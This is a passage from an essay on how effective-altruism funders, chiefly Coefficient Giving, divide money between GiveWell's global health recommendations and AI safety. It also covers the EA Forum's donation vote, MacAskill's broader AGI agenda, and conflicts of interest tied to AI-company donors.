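Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, at first gave well below $100 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations. *Open Phil's 2019 progress & plans update* reports about $70 million for 2018. By July 2026 Coefficient Giving had given more than $1 billion in total, and it then raised its commitment for 2026 alone from $175 million to $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown about as dramatically. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, roughly a third of it to AI safety. Funding for technical safety research grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it did. Coefficient Giving is now due to give similar amounts to AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, though it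 also funds other health work.

Coefficient Giving thinks returns fall more slowly with added spending at GiveWell than in its other health work. When Coefficient Giving lowers its standard for grants, it therefore raises GiveWell's share to keep the last dollar equally useful in both. GiveWell can also place large sums without much work by Coefficient Giving's staff. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer grants also have modest value as diversification, but Otis Reid, who leads the health work, thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for this.

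Donors can use this method to divide money within health, but it is much harder to use between health and AI. Berger wrote that the organisation still makes some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews. Outsiders can't check the result because there is no published standard for AI grants.

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum called the $1 billion commitment a bad decision, arguing that under a wide range of beliefs, AI, biosecurity and several other causes would bring much higher returns over ten years. Another replied that Coefficient Giving has far more money than that, so the commitment may not take anything from those causes. The reply is plausible for 2026, when a lack of staff limits AI grants more than a lack of money does. It is weaker over a longer period, since money unspent in 2026 could pay for AI research later.

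The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, has given most of it to work on AI and other threats to humanity's long-term survival, and doesn't try to balance this against bed nets. Several recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good more money would do at each organisation. A computer program then lets them take turns spending a simulated budget, and Tallinn can give some of them more influence than others. This resembles the family's separate budgets, except that the recommenders disagree much more about projects than about which problem matters. An unusual project can get money even if only one recommender strongly favours it.

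### What effective altruists choose

In late 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a vote on how to divide a small pot of money among charities. According to *Donation Election 2025 winners* (2025), 314 people ranked the charities. The EA Animal Welfare Fund came first, and the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation each received a smaller share. None of the three works on AI. The voters were active forum users who chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the movement. Some may have thought AI safety important but already well funded.

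A month earlier, forum users had debated where to give during a themed week. The thesis of one post listed in *Funding Strategy Week 2025* (2025), by Abraham Rowe, was that a programme's cost-effectiveness often matters less than what its funders would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose a health charity does 10 units of good per dollar. A dollar from someone who would otherwise have funded AI research worth 9 units adds only 1 unit, while a dollar from someone who would have bought a boat adds nearly 10. A movement can therefore do more good by bringing new donors to either cause than by moving its existing donors between them.

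The 2026 surge gives small donors another reason to look beyond GiveWell. In the discussion of *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, one participant wanted more variety in health giving, including support for other evaluators and research on family planning and economic growth. The commitment makes that variety more valuable, because GiveWell now decides where so much money goes.

### A wider range of AI questions

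In October 2025 William MacAskill proposed that effective altruism work to make the transition to a world with AGI go well, and that this work extend far beyond AI safety. His list included how AI systems should behave, whether their welfare matters, how AI persuasion might damage public debate, whether a small group could use AI to seize power, and the rules for settling space. He wanted the movement's existing work on health, animals, AI safety and pandemics to continue.

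MacAskill's questions are a modern form of broad study. They mostly concern what people should do as AI becomes able to transform the world, whereas the 2011 debate mostly compared routes to superintelligence. These questions matter even if technical research succeeds, because someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to take power.

Few people work on these questions, so the first grants may achieve a lot. But most of the answers can't be tested, and the people who could study the questions could often work on AI safety instead. AI systems might also help answer some of them later, so the case for starting now is strongest for questions that governments or companies will decide before then, such as who may give orders to military AI.

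MacAskill works at Forethought, which studies many of these questions, so his proposal would bring attention and money to his organisation. That is no reason to reject his argument, but donors should look for support for it from people who don't work there.

Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving researchers on broad AI strategy left in 2025. Berger wrote in his letter that he was sorry to lose them but thought organisations like Forethought and METR could be excellent places for such work. He also wrote that a good theoretical paper is still far from an actual plan for grants, and that he wanted researchers who could get from one to the other. A donor to broad study might therefore do more good by paying people to turn its findings into proposals than by paying for another paper.

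### Who decides

Some critics say effective altruism recruited people with bed nets and then moved them to AI. Open Philanthropy's reasoning partly supports this complaint. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that one benefit of funding many causes was that the press would understand Open Philanthropy's motives more easily if the case for some of those causes was easy to see. The 10 percent for straightforward charity was also partly meant to earn trust. Organisers mislead newcomers if they use nets mainly to attract people they hope to interest in AI.

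The obvious reply is that donations do pay for bed nets. Based on GiveWell's estimates, Coefficient Giving believes its grants to GiveWell's recommendations have saved over 100,000 lives. GiveWell never turned to AI, and its donors can keep ignoring the subject. Many people also changed their minds because of arguments they heard, which a movement based on evidence and reasoning should allow. Still, organisers can avoid the problem by telling newcomers their own preferred causes at the start.

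Another objection is that people made rich by AI companies have a stake in the answer. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined. A forum user quoted in the article predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

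Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has argued for measures that help companies reduce risks without slowing down. He has also noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who depends on its employees' donations has one indirectly. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't show that, since a funder might doubt the campaign would work.

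This conflict of interest affects which AI projects donors fund more than whether they fund AI work or bed nets. A shareholder in an AI company could lose money if a campaign for a pause in AI development succeeded, but she gains little from funding AI safety instead of malaria prevention.

Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce its own conflict of interest. It will normally give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, so that neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in them, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The shares won't produce cash for some time, and their value is uncertain. The commitment removes one reason to favour those companies, but it doesn't remove friendships, marriages or the hope of large donations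 from their employees. It also gives the foundation a reason to want AI companies to prosper, though that matters less because the foundation doesn't make AI policy.

The last objection is that a few wealthy donors, such as Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn, set priorities that affect people who have no say in them. The objection applies to spending on bed nets as well as AI research. GiveWell has paid for a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya on how they compare saving lives with raising incomes, which at least brings some of the people it wants to help into the decision. AI donors could similarly ask the public which risks they would accept in return for faster progress.

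Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to become less dependent on any single funder, including itself, and is offering money to start new funds that choose their own approaches. That should produce more independent judgement, although Coefficient Giving will decide which funds to start. The objection is stronger when donors pay for work on AI policy, because people can't opt out of a law the way a family can refuse a free bed net.
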